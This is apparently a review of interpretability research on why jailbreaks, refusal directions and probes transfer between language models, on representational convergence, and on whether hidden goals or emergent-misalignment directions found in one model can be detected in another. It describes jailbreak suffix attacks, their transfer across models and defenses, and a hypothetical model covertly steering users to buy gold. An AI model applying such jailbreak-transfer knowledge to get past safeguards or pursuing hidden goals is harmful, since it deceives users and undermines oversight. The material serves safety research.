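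To compute the similarity score, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and took the hidden state of the last token, 80% of the way through the layers. They found each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours in each model and measured the overlap between models as intersection over union. They used harmless instructions so that the score wouldn't simply measure whether two models refuse the same things. They chose a depth of 80% because similarity there predicted transfer best, which may make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would at a depth fixed in advance.

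Jailbreaks that were stronger on the source model were more likely to succeed on the target, and strength predicted success better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had poor transfer, so high similarity may be enough for transfer among ordinary chat models. It isn't necessary, because some pairs with low similarity also had good transfer.

Models can be similar for reasons that also affect their safety training. The 20 models included successive versions of the same product, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, or Gemma 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B. Such models are likely to have the same developer, training data and safety methods as well as similar hidden states, so comparing existing pairs can't show which of these makes their jailbreaks transfer.

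### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity by training a *student* model to imitate a *teacher* model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would keep refusing them. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

They did this for three pairs in which the teacher and student came from different families. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of the 100 nearest neighbours to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Most of the increase came early in training. Imitation within a family, such as Llama 3 8B teaching a 3-billion-parameter Llama, hardly changed the similarity.

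Jailbreaks then transferred better from student to teacher in all three pairs. This held for the fixed set of 10,329 prompts at every threshold the researchers used to select prompts that were strong on the student. It also held for new jailbreaks they made on the student before and after the training.

The increase must have come from something the student learned, either from the teacher's harmless answers or from the training on refusals. The teacher and its safety training didn't change, so the teacher can't have become easier to jailbreak. The student's original training data also stayed the same.

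Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks transfer because they exploit shared representations, and that gaps in safety training don't fully explain the transfer. But training a student to give the teacher's answers makes both the models' outputs and their hidden states more alike. According to the proof by Gupta and colleagues, two networks that compute the same function are vulnerable to the same text attacks regardless of how their hidden states are arranged. The student may have learned to respond to prompts more like the teacher, and the more similar hidden states may be a by-product.

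The proof also helps explain why attacks transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. It allows one network's hidden states to be a stretched version of the other's, as long as the output weights compensate. Stretching can change which inputs are nearest neighbours, so the similarity score can fall while every text attack still transfers between the two networks.

How the researchers selected prompts could also have contributed. They measured transfer only for prompts that were strong on the student, and training changed which prompts those were. Suppose ten prompts work on the student before training, and five of them work on almost any model. If the added practice in refusing makes the student resist the other five, only the widely effective ones remain, and measured transfer to the teacher would rise even if the two models were no more alike. This could be tested by trying the selected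 prompts on models unrelated to the teacher. If the imitation matters, transfer should increase much more for the teacher than for the others.

The 10,000 instructions used to measure similarity came from the same collection as the 52,000 used for training, so the student had probably been trained on the prompts used to compare it with the teacher. Similarity on unfamiliar prompts, including jailbreaks, may have risen less. Angell and colleagues note that transfer didn't follow the similarity score closely during training, and suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

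### When a small change stops transfer

Du and colleagues' main experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. They defended three chat models by using LoRA to train a small set of added weights. This training makes a search for jailbreak suffixes either get stuck or move toward suffixes containing certain tokens that let a defender recognise them. In all three model families, suffixes made on the original models had a 0% success rate on the defended versions. Suffixes made on the defended versions still had limited success on the originals in some families.

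The added weights take up about 16 megabytes, and the defended models scored within about 4 points of the originals on a broad knowledge test. The two versions of each model probably represent ordinary text in much the same way. If so, they are highly similar, yet jailbreaks rarely transfer between them. Angell and colleagues never found that combination among their 20 models.

This counts against the idea that similarity on harmless prompts guarantees transfer, but not against the narrower idea that a jailbreak transfers when both models represent the jailbreak in similar ways. Du and colleagues trained their models on harmful requests with suffixes, so the hidden states for those prompts may have changed a lot while the hidden states for harmless instructions stayed nearly the same. Comparing the two versions separately on harmless instructions and on requests with suffixes would show whether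 this happened. Measuring the push in both versions would show whether the suffixes still reduce the defended model's refusal signal and fail for some other reason.

The 0% figure also needs care, because Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if its suffix contains too few telltale tokens to be traced. When they used the attack designed for transfer to make suffixes directly on the defended models, they reported a 0% success rate, even though those suffixes produced 91 harmful answers to 300 requests, all from traceable suffixes. The traceability requirement matters less for suffixes made on the original models, because nothing in that search favoured the telltale tokens. Still, the rate of harmful answers, whether or not the suffixes are traceable, would measure transfer better.

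Ordinary safety training has a much weaker effect on which jailbreaks transfer. Chang and colleagues found almost the same vulnerabilities in models that differed only in the order of their safety examples. So training specifically against suffixes, rather than further training in general, probably stopped the suffixes in Du and colleagues' experiment.

### Other reasons for a shared weakness

Chang and colleagues took the 10% of their jailbreak prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked only about 7% less often on a model from a different training run with the same data, and 8% less often on a model trained on different data. An attacker would see excellent transfer, but mostly because these prompts work well on models in general, so it would be weak evidence about any particular pair of models.

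How jailbreaks ranked against each other did depend on whether two models shared an initial training run. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates by how well they worked on each model. The same template ranked first on both models in 67% of pairs from the same initial run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs with the same data. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed on the other model in about 2% of same-run pairs and 25% of different-run pairs.

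Two models may share a weakness because their safety data leaves out the same cases. But identical safety data doesn't guarantee identical weaknesses. All the models in Chang and colleagues' main experiment had the same safety data, and they still differed in which prompts worked on them. When Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other safety data, the difference between same-run and different-run pairs was practically unchanged, at 0.178 compared with 0.175. The difference therefore doesn't depend on one set of safety data, though this result doesn't show how much transfer falls when the source and target have different safety data.

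**Shared training data.** In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that image classifiers trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. These patterns help predict the right label, but small changes to a picture can disturb them. Language models could share weaknesses for a similar reason. Chang and colleagues found that the training corpus accounted for about half the variation in how often their models could be jailbroken, but little of the variation in which prompts worked. Their models had only one billion parameters and a common design, so shared data may matter differently for large models from rival companies, especially when one model has been trained on the other's answers.

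The shared-representations explanation fits the finding that models from the same training run have the most similar vulnerabilities, because these models start safety training with identical hidden states. But they also start with identical outputs, so the comparison, like Angell and colleagues' training experiment, changes hidden states and outputs at the same time.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

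A first step is to correct for how effective each prompt is in general and how easy each target is to jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak works on 40% of attempts across all models, and one target is 20 percentage points easier to jailbreak than average. Adding the two gives a predicted success rate of 60% for that jailbreak on that target. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the prompt's general strength and the target's general weakness are enough to explain the result. If it succeeds 85% of the time, and other jailbreaks that work unusually well on the source also exceed their predictions on this target, the two models share a weakness that most models lack. Chang and colleagues made a similar correction for templates and requests among their own models. Correcting for prompt and target in Angell and colleagues' 20 models would show whether similarity still predicts transfer after the effect of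 widely effective prompts is removed.

Researchers could isolate the effect of safety training by training copies of several base models on each of several safety datasets. They could then compare jailbreak transfer between models that share only a base model and models that share only the safety data. If gaps in the safety data explain transfer, models trained on the same safety data should have similar vulnerabilities even when their base models differ.

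Separating the effect of similar outputs from that of similar hidden states is harder, because training one model to imitate another changes both. Researchers could first measure how closely two models' next-token probabilities agree on the same text, then check whether nearest-neighbour overlap still predicts transfer among pairs with equal agreement. A stronger test would be to train two students to match a teacher's outputs equally well, but train only one to match the arrangement of the teacher's hidden states too. If jailbreaks made for that student transferred better to the teacher, then similar hidden states would contribute to transfer beyond the effect of similar outputs.

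Even that result would concern the whole arrangement of hidden states, not a particular direction. To test the refusal direction, researchers could carry it from the source into the target with a map fitted on relevant text. They could then measure how far each jailbreak pushes the target's hidden states away from the carried direction, the target's native direction and control directions. The two models' refusal directions would correspond in the way that matters for jailbreaks if the push measured with the carried direction predicted which jailbreaks work on the target about as well as the push measured with the native one, and the control directions did not. Adding the carried direction and seeing the target refuse would not be enough, because a strong refusal vector can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

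## Whether transfer grows with model size

If separately trained models become more alike as they grow, directions and jailbreaks found in small open models should work better on larger ones. But transfer is measured in several ways that need not rise together: how similar the models' hidden states are, how well a map between them fits, how much of the effect of the target model's own direction a transferred direction recovers, and how often jailbreaks found on one model succeed on another. A larger model could resemble the source model more closely and still resist more of the jailbreaks found on the source, because its developer had trained it better to refuse.

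Size also doesn't reliably predict ability. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 chat models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Gemma 2 2B answered 65% correctly, while OLMo 2 7B answered 28%. Ordering models by ability can therefore give a different trend in transfer from ordering them by parameter count.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

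In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different data for different purposes. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Text and pictures correspond to the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should represent the world behind them in a similar way. Part of the evidence was that the better a language model was, the more its arrangement of captions resembled vision models' arrangement of the matching pictures.

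Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One cause is width. If two models' hidden states consisted of independent random numbers, their CKA would be about

d / (n + d)

where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the score would be 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 chances of a lucky score, and two with 80 layers offer 6,400.

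The formula overestimates the distortion in real models, whose hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. When Armstrong and colleagues shuffled the pairing of prompts between models, average CKA halfway through the layers fell from 0.84 to 0.01. Researchers therefore have to measure the distortion in each study.

Gröger and colleagues measured it by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They recalculated the score many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and found the level τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

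(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Suppose a narrow model scores 0.60 with a τ of 0.50, and a wide one scores 0.84 with a τ of 0.80. Both have a corrected score of 0.20, so the wide model's apparent advantage disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, and the CKA scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, since chance overlap doesn't depend on width and the measure needed little correction. They conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

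A correlation of 0.85 shows that neighbour overlap rises consistently with ability, but it doesn't measure how large the rise is. The tests also compared language models with vision models, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer between two language models.

### Neighbours, distances and the overall arrangement

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that convergence is only local. CKA depends on exact distances and neighbour overlap does not, so the two measures differ in more than whether they compare global or local structure. To compare the overall arrangement of inputs without using exact distances, the paper computes each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After the same correction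 for chance, this overlap also rose with model capacity.

The tree may be less global than it appears. If no two distances are equal, it includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree's links. This may be why tree overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with ordinary neighbour overlap.

You et al. also measured overlap while requiring distances to match between models, which matters more for transfer. At a mild setting, a shared link counted half if one model's distance was twice the other's, and the two overlap measures kept 83 to 86% of their value. At a strict setting, a 1% difference in distance reduced a link's weight to 37%, and the measures kept only about 6%. The increase in overlap with model capacity also weakened as the requirement became stricter. So larger models are more alike in which inputs they place close together,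 but there is much less evidence that they are becoming rotated copies of each other, because a rotation would preserve every distance.

Language models can agree more on the overall arrangement of texts than on which texts are closest to each other. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models by ranking the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and correlating the ranks between models. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of web texts. It was about 0.10 when they kept only pairs in which one text was among the closest 0.5% to the other in at least one model, and 0.31 when they used the closest 20%.

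For example, suppose two models both place sentences about football, cooking and law in three widely separated groups, but arrange the sentences within each group differently. Most pairs of sentences come from different groups, so most of the large distances are similar in both models, but the close neighbours differ. Wu and Khosla simulated this with 20 points in five groups and obtained a correlation of 0.93 over all pairs and −0.16 among the closest. When they kept the arrangement within each group and moved the groups around, the correlation was 0.14 over all pairs and 1 among the closest.

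The way Wu and Khosla selected close pairs may make local agreement look weaker than it is. They kept a pair if it was close in either model, so a kept pair that was not close in one model had to be close in the other, which lowers the correlation. But the same pattern appeared with a smoother weighting that favoured pairs close in both models.

Wu and Khosla's result is about how high agreement is, so it is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' result about how agreement changes with model size. Suppose that overall agreement is 0.50 between small models and 0.51 between large ones, while local agreement rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Overall agreement would be higher at both sizes, but only local agreement would grow noticeably. Wu and Khosla also make this distinction. The "scale" in their title refers to the range of distances rather than to model size.

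Some of the agreement they measured doesn't depend on meaning. Even for lists of made-up words, the correlation over all pairs was 0.31.

### Similarity without a shared use

Models can be similar without having learned anything. Usama and Chang compared trained models with untrained ones that had random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained models, at 0.592 versus 0.435. Chance can't explain this overlap, since random lists of five neighbours among 800 problems would almost never match. Usama and Chang attribute most of the similarity to the models' common architecture. Texts that share many words probably also receive similar hidden states in any untrained network of this kind.

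The figure of 0.612 seems to average over layers with very different scores. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The trained models had a CKA of 0.875 before that point, about the same as the untrained ones, and 0.274 after it. Armstrong and colleagues measured a smaller drop, from an average of 0.87 a quarter of the way through their models to 0.76 at the last layer.

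An untrained model has no refusal direction, so a high similarity score can't by itself show that tools will transfer. Murphy and Brostow made a more useful comparison, finding that their directions for words agreed less between models when random layers replaced the trained ones. Training therefore made models more alike in how their hidden states affect their output, even though it made the hidden states that Usama and Chang compared less alike.

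Usama and Chang also found that models were more similar on problems that most of them failed (average CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). The gap was nearly the same when they included models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. In mathematics, however, similarity was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). They suggest that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so models that succeed must work alike, while other subjects allow more variety. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say that it needs independent testing.

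The final experiments tested whether models use the information they share. Probes trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly were 66% accurate on other models, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions that the probes used changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved, but 5.5% of answers on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved.

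Usama and Chang's probe predicts whether a model's answer will be right, not which answer it will give. A model could represent a question as difficult without using that information to choose an answer, so their test supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that shared information has little influence on the models' predictions. Some shared directions do affect behaviour, since removing the refusal direction has a large effect even when the direction comes from another model.

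### Why better models might agree more

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose how similarity could grow with training. They assume that text has layers of hidden structure, from abstract meaning down to individual words, and that different languages share only the upper layers. To test this, they generated artificial languages from four-level grammars. Two languages had the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols lower down. They then trained small transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, to predict the next symbol.

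Even when each model had learned only one of the two languages, the models' hidden states for a sentence and its translation were similar, especially in the middle layers. In the theory, this is because the early layers combine symbols into increasingly abstract units, the middle layers represent the most abstract units, and the late layers convert them back into symbols of a particular language.

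The amount of data matters because a model learns the lower rules first. With little data, it learns mainly rules that apply only to its own language. With more data, it also learns the upper rules, which both languages share, so its middle layers become more like those of the other model. A larger network could have the same effect if it learned more of the structure. The theory also suggests that similarity should level off once both models have learned everything the languages share.

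Doshi and colleagues distinguish this similarity from alignment, in which the shared information also has the same coordinates. In their experiments, a single model aligned its two languages only when enough of its training sentences mixed them. Two separately trained models could therefore become more similar with size and still need a map to transfer a direction from one to the other.

### Whether maps fit better

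Raw hidden states that don't match can still match after mapping. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, tested whether this matters more in larger models. They used image models from five families, with 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Each model processed pictures of the same 16,384 astronomical objects from two sky surveys that differed in filters, depth and resolution.

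The researchers fitted a ridge map from a model's hidden states for one survey to its hidden states for the other, using 13,107 objects, and tested it on the remaining 3,277. They compared each object's ten nearest neighbours before and after applying the map. Average overlap rose from 0.022 to 0.042, when chance would give about 0.003.

Mapping improved overlap more in larger models, with the gain growing by 0.007 for each tenfold increase in size. All five model families showed this effect. It persisted when every model's hidden states were reduced to 256 dimensions, so the wider hidden states of larger models, which give a map more numbers to work with, can't be the only cause.

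Rotations don't change which neighbours are closest, so the ridge maps must have produced the improvement by stretching some directions more than others. Most of the gain typically came from about 5% of each map's directions. Larger models thus became easier to translate between the two surveys without a comparable increase in similarity before mapping.

The study provides limited evidence about language models. Its main test mapped between two kinds of picture within one model, not between separately trained models. An overlap of 0.042 means that only about 4% of neighbours matched on average. When Hoy and colleagues reversed the map, the effect was weaker and appeared in only four of the five families.

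Anyone repeating the test on language models would also have to account for how much text the maps are fitted on. A map between two models of width 2,048 has about 4 million entries, while a map between two models of width 8,192 has about 67 million. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, maps fitted on 600 varied prompts explained 27% of the variance halfway through the models, while maps fitted on 5,400 prompts covering the same subjects explained 47%. If researchers used the same small sample at every model size, maps between large models could fit worse simply because they have more entries to estimate.

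### Carried directions from one billion to 72 billion parameters

When the map's training text included relevant prompts, Armstrong and colleagues found no sign that refusal steering depended on model size. A refusal direction from Llama 3.2 1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama 3.1 70B, and a direction from the 70B model had 96% of the native effect in the 1B model. The table shows the rank correlations of recovery with the size gap between the models and with the source's size relative to the target's. A positive number in the last column means that transfer worked better when the source was relatively large.

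| Tool and text used to fit the map | Difference in size | Relative size of source |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, ordinary questions | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Refusal, with task text | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| ARC, ordinary questions | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| ARC, with task text | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA, ordinary questions | −0.31 | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA, with task text | 0.04 | −0.29 |

Maps fitted on task text already recovered close to 100% of refusal in the smallest models, so larger models had little room to improve. Maps fitted on ordinary questions left more room, but recovery still didn't increase with model size. Average recovery was lowest in Qwen2.5 7B, at 12%, and highest in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, at 81%.

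The clear exception is the direction that picks correct answers on ARC, which transferred better from larger sources. With task text, every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters had an average recovery of at least 86%, while results from the two smallest sources ranged from −25 to 89% across targets. This is probably because the direction barely worked in those two models, and a poor direction will transfer poorly however well the source and target correspond. Using the direction changed the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 37 to 34% and that of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 45 to 49%. Armstrong and colleagues excluded both as targets for this test but kept them as sources.

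Ayushi Agarwal reports that steering between models works for most concepts above about 1.7 billion parameters and becomes less reliable below that. In Armstrong and colleagues' refusal experiments, however, the two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of the native effect. The findings may be compatible, since Agarwal tested other concepts and Armstrong and colleagues fitted their maps on text chosen for refusal.

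Agarwal's study also had much smaller effects. According to Pinto, the win rate was 71.0% for carried vectors, 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between carried and native vectors was not statistically significant. These averages give a recovery of 5.3/2.3, or about 230%, which mainly reflects how unstable the ratio is when the native effect is only 2.3 points. With effects this small, five models are too few to locate a size threshold precisely.

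Small models may also look worse at transfer because their own steering vectors are weaker. Llama 3.2 1B's native refusal direction raised refusals by only about 50 points, one of the smallest effects in Armstrong and colleagues' study. The same model was the target in six of the eight weakest runs among the 500 that added only 16 requests of each kind to the map's training text.

Murphy and Brostow compared the directions for words in 23 language models with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. They measured how similar the directions were, not how much of an effect survived transfer. In late layers, CKA between model families rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size, with nearly all of the rise below about a billion parameters. They used a version of CKA that corrects for chance agreement in a limited sample of words, so the objection from Gröger and colleagues applies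 less to this result.

Armstrong and colleagues may have seen no trend in refusal because the plateau begins at about the size of the smallest model they tested. The plateau would also fit Doshi and colleagues' theory if billion-parameter models had already learned most of what they share about common words. Murphy and Brostow tested only single words, so transfer of more complicated concepts could level off at a larger model size.

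Larger target models were no easier to steer with directions from other models. When researchers rotated word directions from language models into Qwen3-VL to change what it reported seeing, they succeeded in 84% of tests with the 2-billion-parameter version and 77% with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions.

### Jailbreaks and stronger defences

For jailbreaks, the evidence of a size trend comes from Angell and colleagues, who compared how similar two models are with how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. The relationship was much tighter among pairs in which both models had at least 14 billion parameters than among all pairs. They conclude that it strengthens as models grow.

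Only six of the 20 models were that large, which gives 15 pairs. Three of the six were the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, and two were Qwen2.5 models, so a few related pairs could make the trend look tighter than it is. Testing large models from six developers would be more informative.

A tighter relationship also doesn't mean that jailbreaks succeed more often. Suppose 400 of 1,000 jailbreaks work on an older model and only 20 work on its successor. If those 20 were the strongest on the source model, strength on the source would predict success on the successor almost perfectly, even though the transfer rate had fallen from 40% to 2%. The AUROC that Angell and colleagues used measures how well strength on the source predicts success, so it can rise while a model becomes much harder to jailbreak.

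In Zou and colleagues' 2023 experiment, a jailbreak suffix that often worked on Claude 1 almost never worked on Claude 2. The newer model may have had less in common with the source models, but better safety training or a filter could also have caused the drop without any change in how the model represents concepts. The success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

One way to separate these explanations would be to compare transferred jailbreaks with jailbreaks made directly on the target, much as recovery compares carried and native directions. Suppose that direct attacks succeed on 80% of requests to an older model and 10% of requests to a newer one, while transferred attacks succeed on 40% and 5%. Transferred attacks are half as successful as direct ones on both models, so the fall in transfer from 40% to 5% would reflect greater resistance to attacks in general.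 If direct attacks had still succeeded on 80% of requests to the newer model, the same fall would suggest that its weaknesses differed from the source's.

This comparison needs a target on which direct attacks work often enough to measure. It also needs an equally strong search for attacks on both targets, since a new model may appear robust only because nobody has yet designed a good attack for it.

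### Larger and closed models

The studies described here test the transfer of directions between models with up to 72 billion parameters, and jailbreak similarity in models with up to 70 billion. There is little evidence near the top of that range. Armstrong and colleagues ran their two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, with weights rounded to four bits to save memory. Usama and Chang extended their comparison to the same two models, and they caution that the pattern could change above 400 billion parameters.

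Very large models often differ in design as well as size. All 11 of Armstrong and colleagues' models use all their weights for every token, whereas many larger models use only a few expert subnetworks per token. GPT-OSS 20B also has this design, and Bakker and Louizos's probes often transferred poorly to it. If transfer fails on a much larger model, the cause could therefore be the model's design rather than its size.

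Outside researchers can test whether a jailbreak transfers to the largest closed models, but they can't transfer a direction into one or compare its hidden states with another model's, because companies normally don't give customers access to a model's activations. Developers could run these tests on their own models. Outside researchers could extend the range of sizes tested by using freely downloadable models with hundreds of billions of parameters, although fitting and testing maps on them would take far more computing power than most of the experiments so far.

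## Whether a goal found in one model could be located in another

If researchers found a direction behind a hidden goal in one model, they could try to transfer it to other models and check those for the same goal. The transfers described so far used directions for things like sentiment, single words or refusal. None involved a goal, and success with those directions doesn't guarantee success with a goal.

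### Concepts, dispositions and goals

A direction may stand for a *concept* that the model understands, such as gold, or for a *disposition* to respond in a certain way, such as by refusing. A model with a *goal* chooses different actions in different situations because they lead to the same result. If the goal is to get people to buy gold, the model might recommend it to a retired couple, leave other investments out of a spreadsheet and slip a warning about inflation into a short story, actions that have little in common except their purpose.

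In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) define a goal as something a model commits to before acting, can achieve by different means, and keeps active while acting. They looked for these properties in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B as it wrote programs from prompts that listed two to four steps, and found 122 attention heads whose output carried the next step. Using that output from a single token, three tokens before it began writing the code, the model could describe the step correctly more than 90% of the time. When they copied the output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model carried out the same step in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The output also stayed recognisably similar while the model wrote the step.

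The model appeared to keep re-reading its goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward from token to token. When 250 of its attention heads read a different task description, the model switched to the next step of that task in about 94% of cases. A goal acquired in training isn't written in the prompt, so it may work differently inside the model.

A model can also represent a goal without having it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS 20B as it moved through a grid toward a target square, and found the positions of the agent and the target in the model's hidden states. A model that only described another agent's moves would also need to represent the target's position.

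### How a carried direction could mislead

Suppose developers train model A to get people to buy gold, while model B has no such goal. Researchers find a direction in A that is active when A promotes gold, and apply it to B. B's hidden states score high along this direction whenever a conversation mentions gold, because B also represents the concept of gold. Adding the direction to B's hidden states makes B recommend gold. Both results look like evidence of a goal that B does not have.

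The map itself can cause this mistake. Suppose one number in A's hidden state is 1 when the conversation is about gold, and another is 1 when A is trying to sell it. B has only a number for gold. If A tries to sell gold in every conversation about it in the text used to fit the map, A's two numbers are always equal there. Ridge regression then predicts B's gold number by giving each of them a weight of about one half. The map therefore turns the direction (1, 1) in A into the plain concept of gold in B, at full strength.

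The opposite error is to miss a goal that B has and A lacks. A map can't add information that is missing from A's hidden states, so a direction carried over from A will match the goal only by accident. For example, if B secretly favours one country, A's direction for that country may show when B is discussing it, but not that B favours it.

A probe moved to another model can also fail even though that model encodes the information, as happened when Bakker and Louizos moved probes for common misconceptions into Llama 3.2 3B. Further training can have the same effect within one model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) built a probe that predicted which tasks Qwen3.5 122B preferred, then trained the model to be sadistic. The original probe's scores had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadistic model's preferences, compared with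 0.71 for a new probe.

### Emergent misalignment in four model families

The closest experiment to transferring a goal involves *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues first produced it by training models to write insecure code. Syed trained four small chat models (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Ministral 3 3B) on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code.

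The study measured only one symptom, answers that contained code or referred to insecure programming. Syed gave each model 115 prompts, only 15 of them about coding, and counted these answers with a pattern-matching program, which would have missed harmful advice in plain English. The count rose from 4 before training to between 43 and 76 afterwards.

For each model, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state before the training from the average after it, at the last token of the prompt and the final layer. Removing this direction from the trained model lowered the count by 21 to 51. Random and perpendicular directions of the same length had almost no effect in three of the models, but in Gemma the effect of random directions varied with the ones drawn. Adding the direction to the original models raised the count from 4 to 14 in Qwen and not at all in the others, so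 adding it was rarely enough to produce the behaviour.

Syed then used ridge maps to carry each direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 transfers lowered the count by 13 to 46, and the other six by at most 1. The table shows the six that worked. The last column lists controls of equal length that had at least half the carried direction's effect. "Wrong origin" means a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model.

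| Source and target | Count before | Count after | Controls with at least half the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | Random, wrong origin |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | Random, perpendicular, wrong origin |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | Random, perpendicular, wrong origin |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | Random, perpendicular |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | Random, perpendicular, wrong origin |
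| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | Random, perpendicular, wrong origin |

For every successful transfer, at least two controls had a similar effect. Syed concludes that transferred directions change behaviour by disrupting the target model in a general way, and recommends finding the direction separately in each model.

### Why the result differs from refusal

Armstrong and colleagues also used ridge maps, but their transferred refusal directions worked about as well as the target model's own, while random directions had almost no effect. Their results likely differ from Syed's partly because of steering strength. Random directions barely affected Qwen when they were as long as Qwen's own direction, but had a large effect when they were as long as the one transferred from Gemma. This suggests that the transferred direction was probably much longer than Qwen's own, or that Syed applied it more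 strongly.

Syed's other measurements fit this explanation. Training had shifted the hidden states, relative to their ordinary spread, by 614 in Gemma, 96 in Qwen, 24 in Ministral and 19 in Llama. Transfer worked in all six cases where the source model had a larger shift than the target, and in no others. A map fitted on ordinary variation would turn an unusually large shift in the source into an unusually large push in the target. Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as strong "donors" of misalignment directions and Llama as a "receiver", but the pattern may reflect only the size of the push.

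The effect also depends on where the hidden state is changed. Syed changed it only at the last token of the prompt and at the final layer. If he changed that layer's output, as the description suggests, no later layer could process the change, and it could directly affect only the first token of the answer. A model about to begin with code might then begin with an ordinary word and continue in prose. Any large enough change could do this. Armstrong and colleagues usually added the refusal direction at every token and halfway through the model, where many later layers could still process it.

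Syed's successful transfers only suppressed a behaviour, whereas the directions that Armstrong and colleagues transferred could also cause refusal. Refusal is harder to produce by accident, since a random disturbance can easily stop a model from writing code but will rarely make it decline a harmless request.

The data used to build the map may have contributed to the result. Refusal transfer improved greatly once Armstrong and colleagues added 32 relevant prompts. Syed's maps appear to be based on the same 115 prompts as the rest of the study, and on what the paper calls "aligned activations". That term could mean matched pairs of hidden states, or hidden states from before the insecure-code training. If it means hidden states from before the training, the maps were built without any examples of the change they had to transfer.

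The two directions also come from different comparisons. The refusal direction is computed from two kinds of prompt in one model, while Syed's is computed from a model before and after training, so it includes everything the training changed. To check for this, Syed trained Qwen on secure code with the same settings and found an effect size of 0.0. This is surprising because a mean difference separates the two averages that define it unless they are identical, so the secure-code training would need to have left Qwen's average hidden state almost unchanged.

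A better version of the experiment would fit the map on both versions of each model, steer at a middle layer, and use a strength at which random directions have no effect. Syed's result shows only that these transfers were not specific, so misalignment directions might still transfer.

### Misalignment in models with a common base

Within one model family, different kinds of bad training seem to have a similar internal effect. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues took a misalignment direction from one version of a Qwen2.5 model and used it to suppress bad behaviour in versions trained differently.

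In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of a model responsible for emergent misalignment. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, each on a different kind of bad advice: harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous extreme sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of all three lists sharing even one head would be less than one in a thousand.

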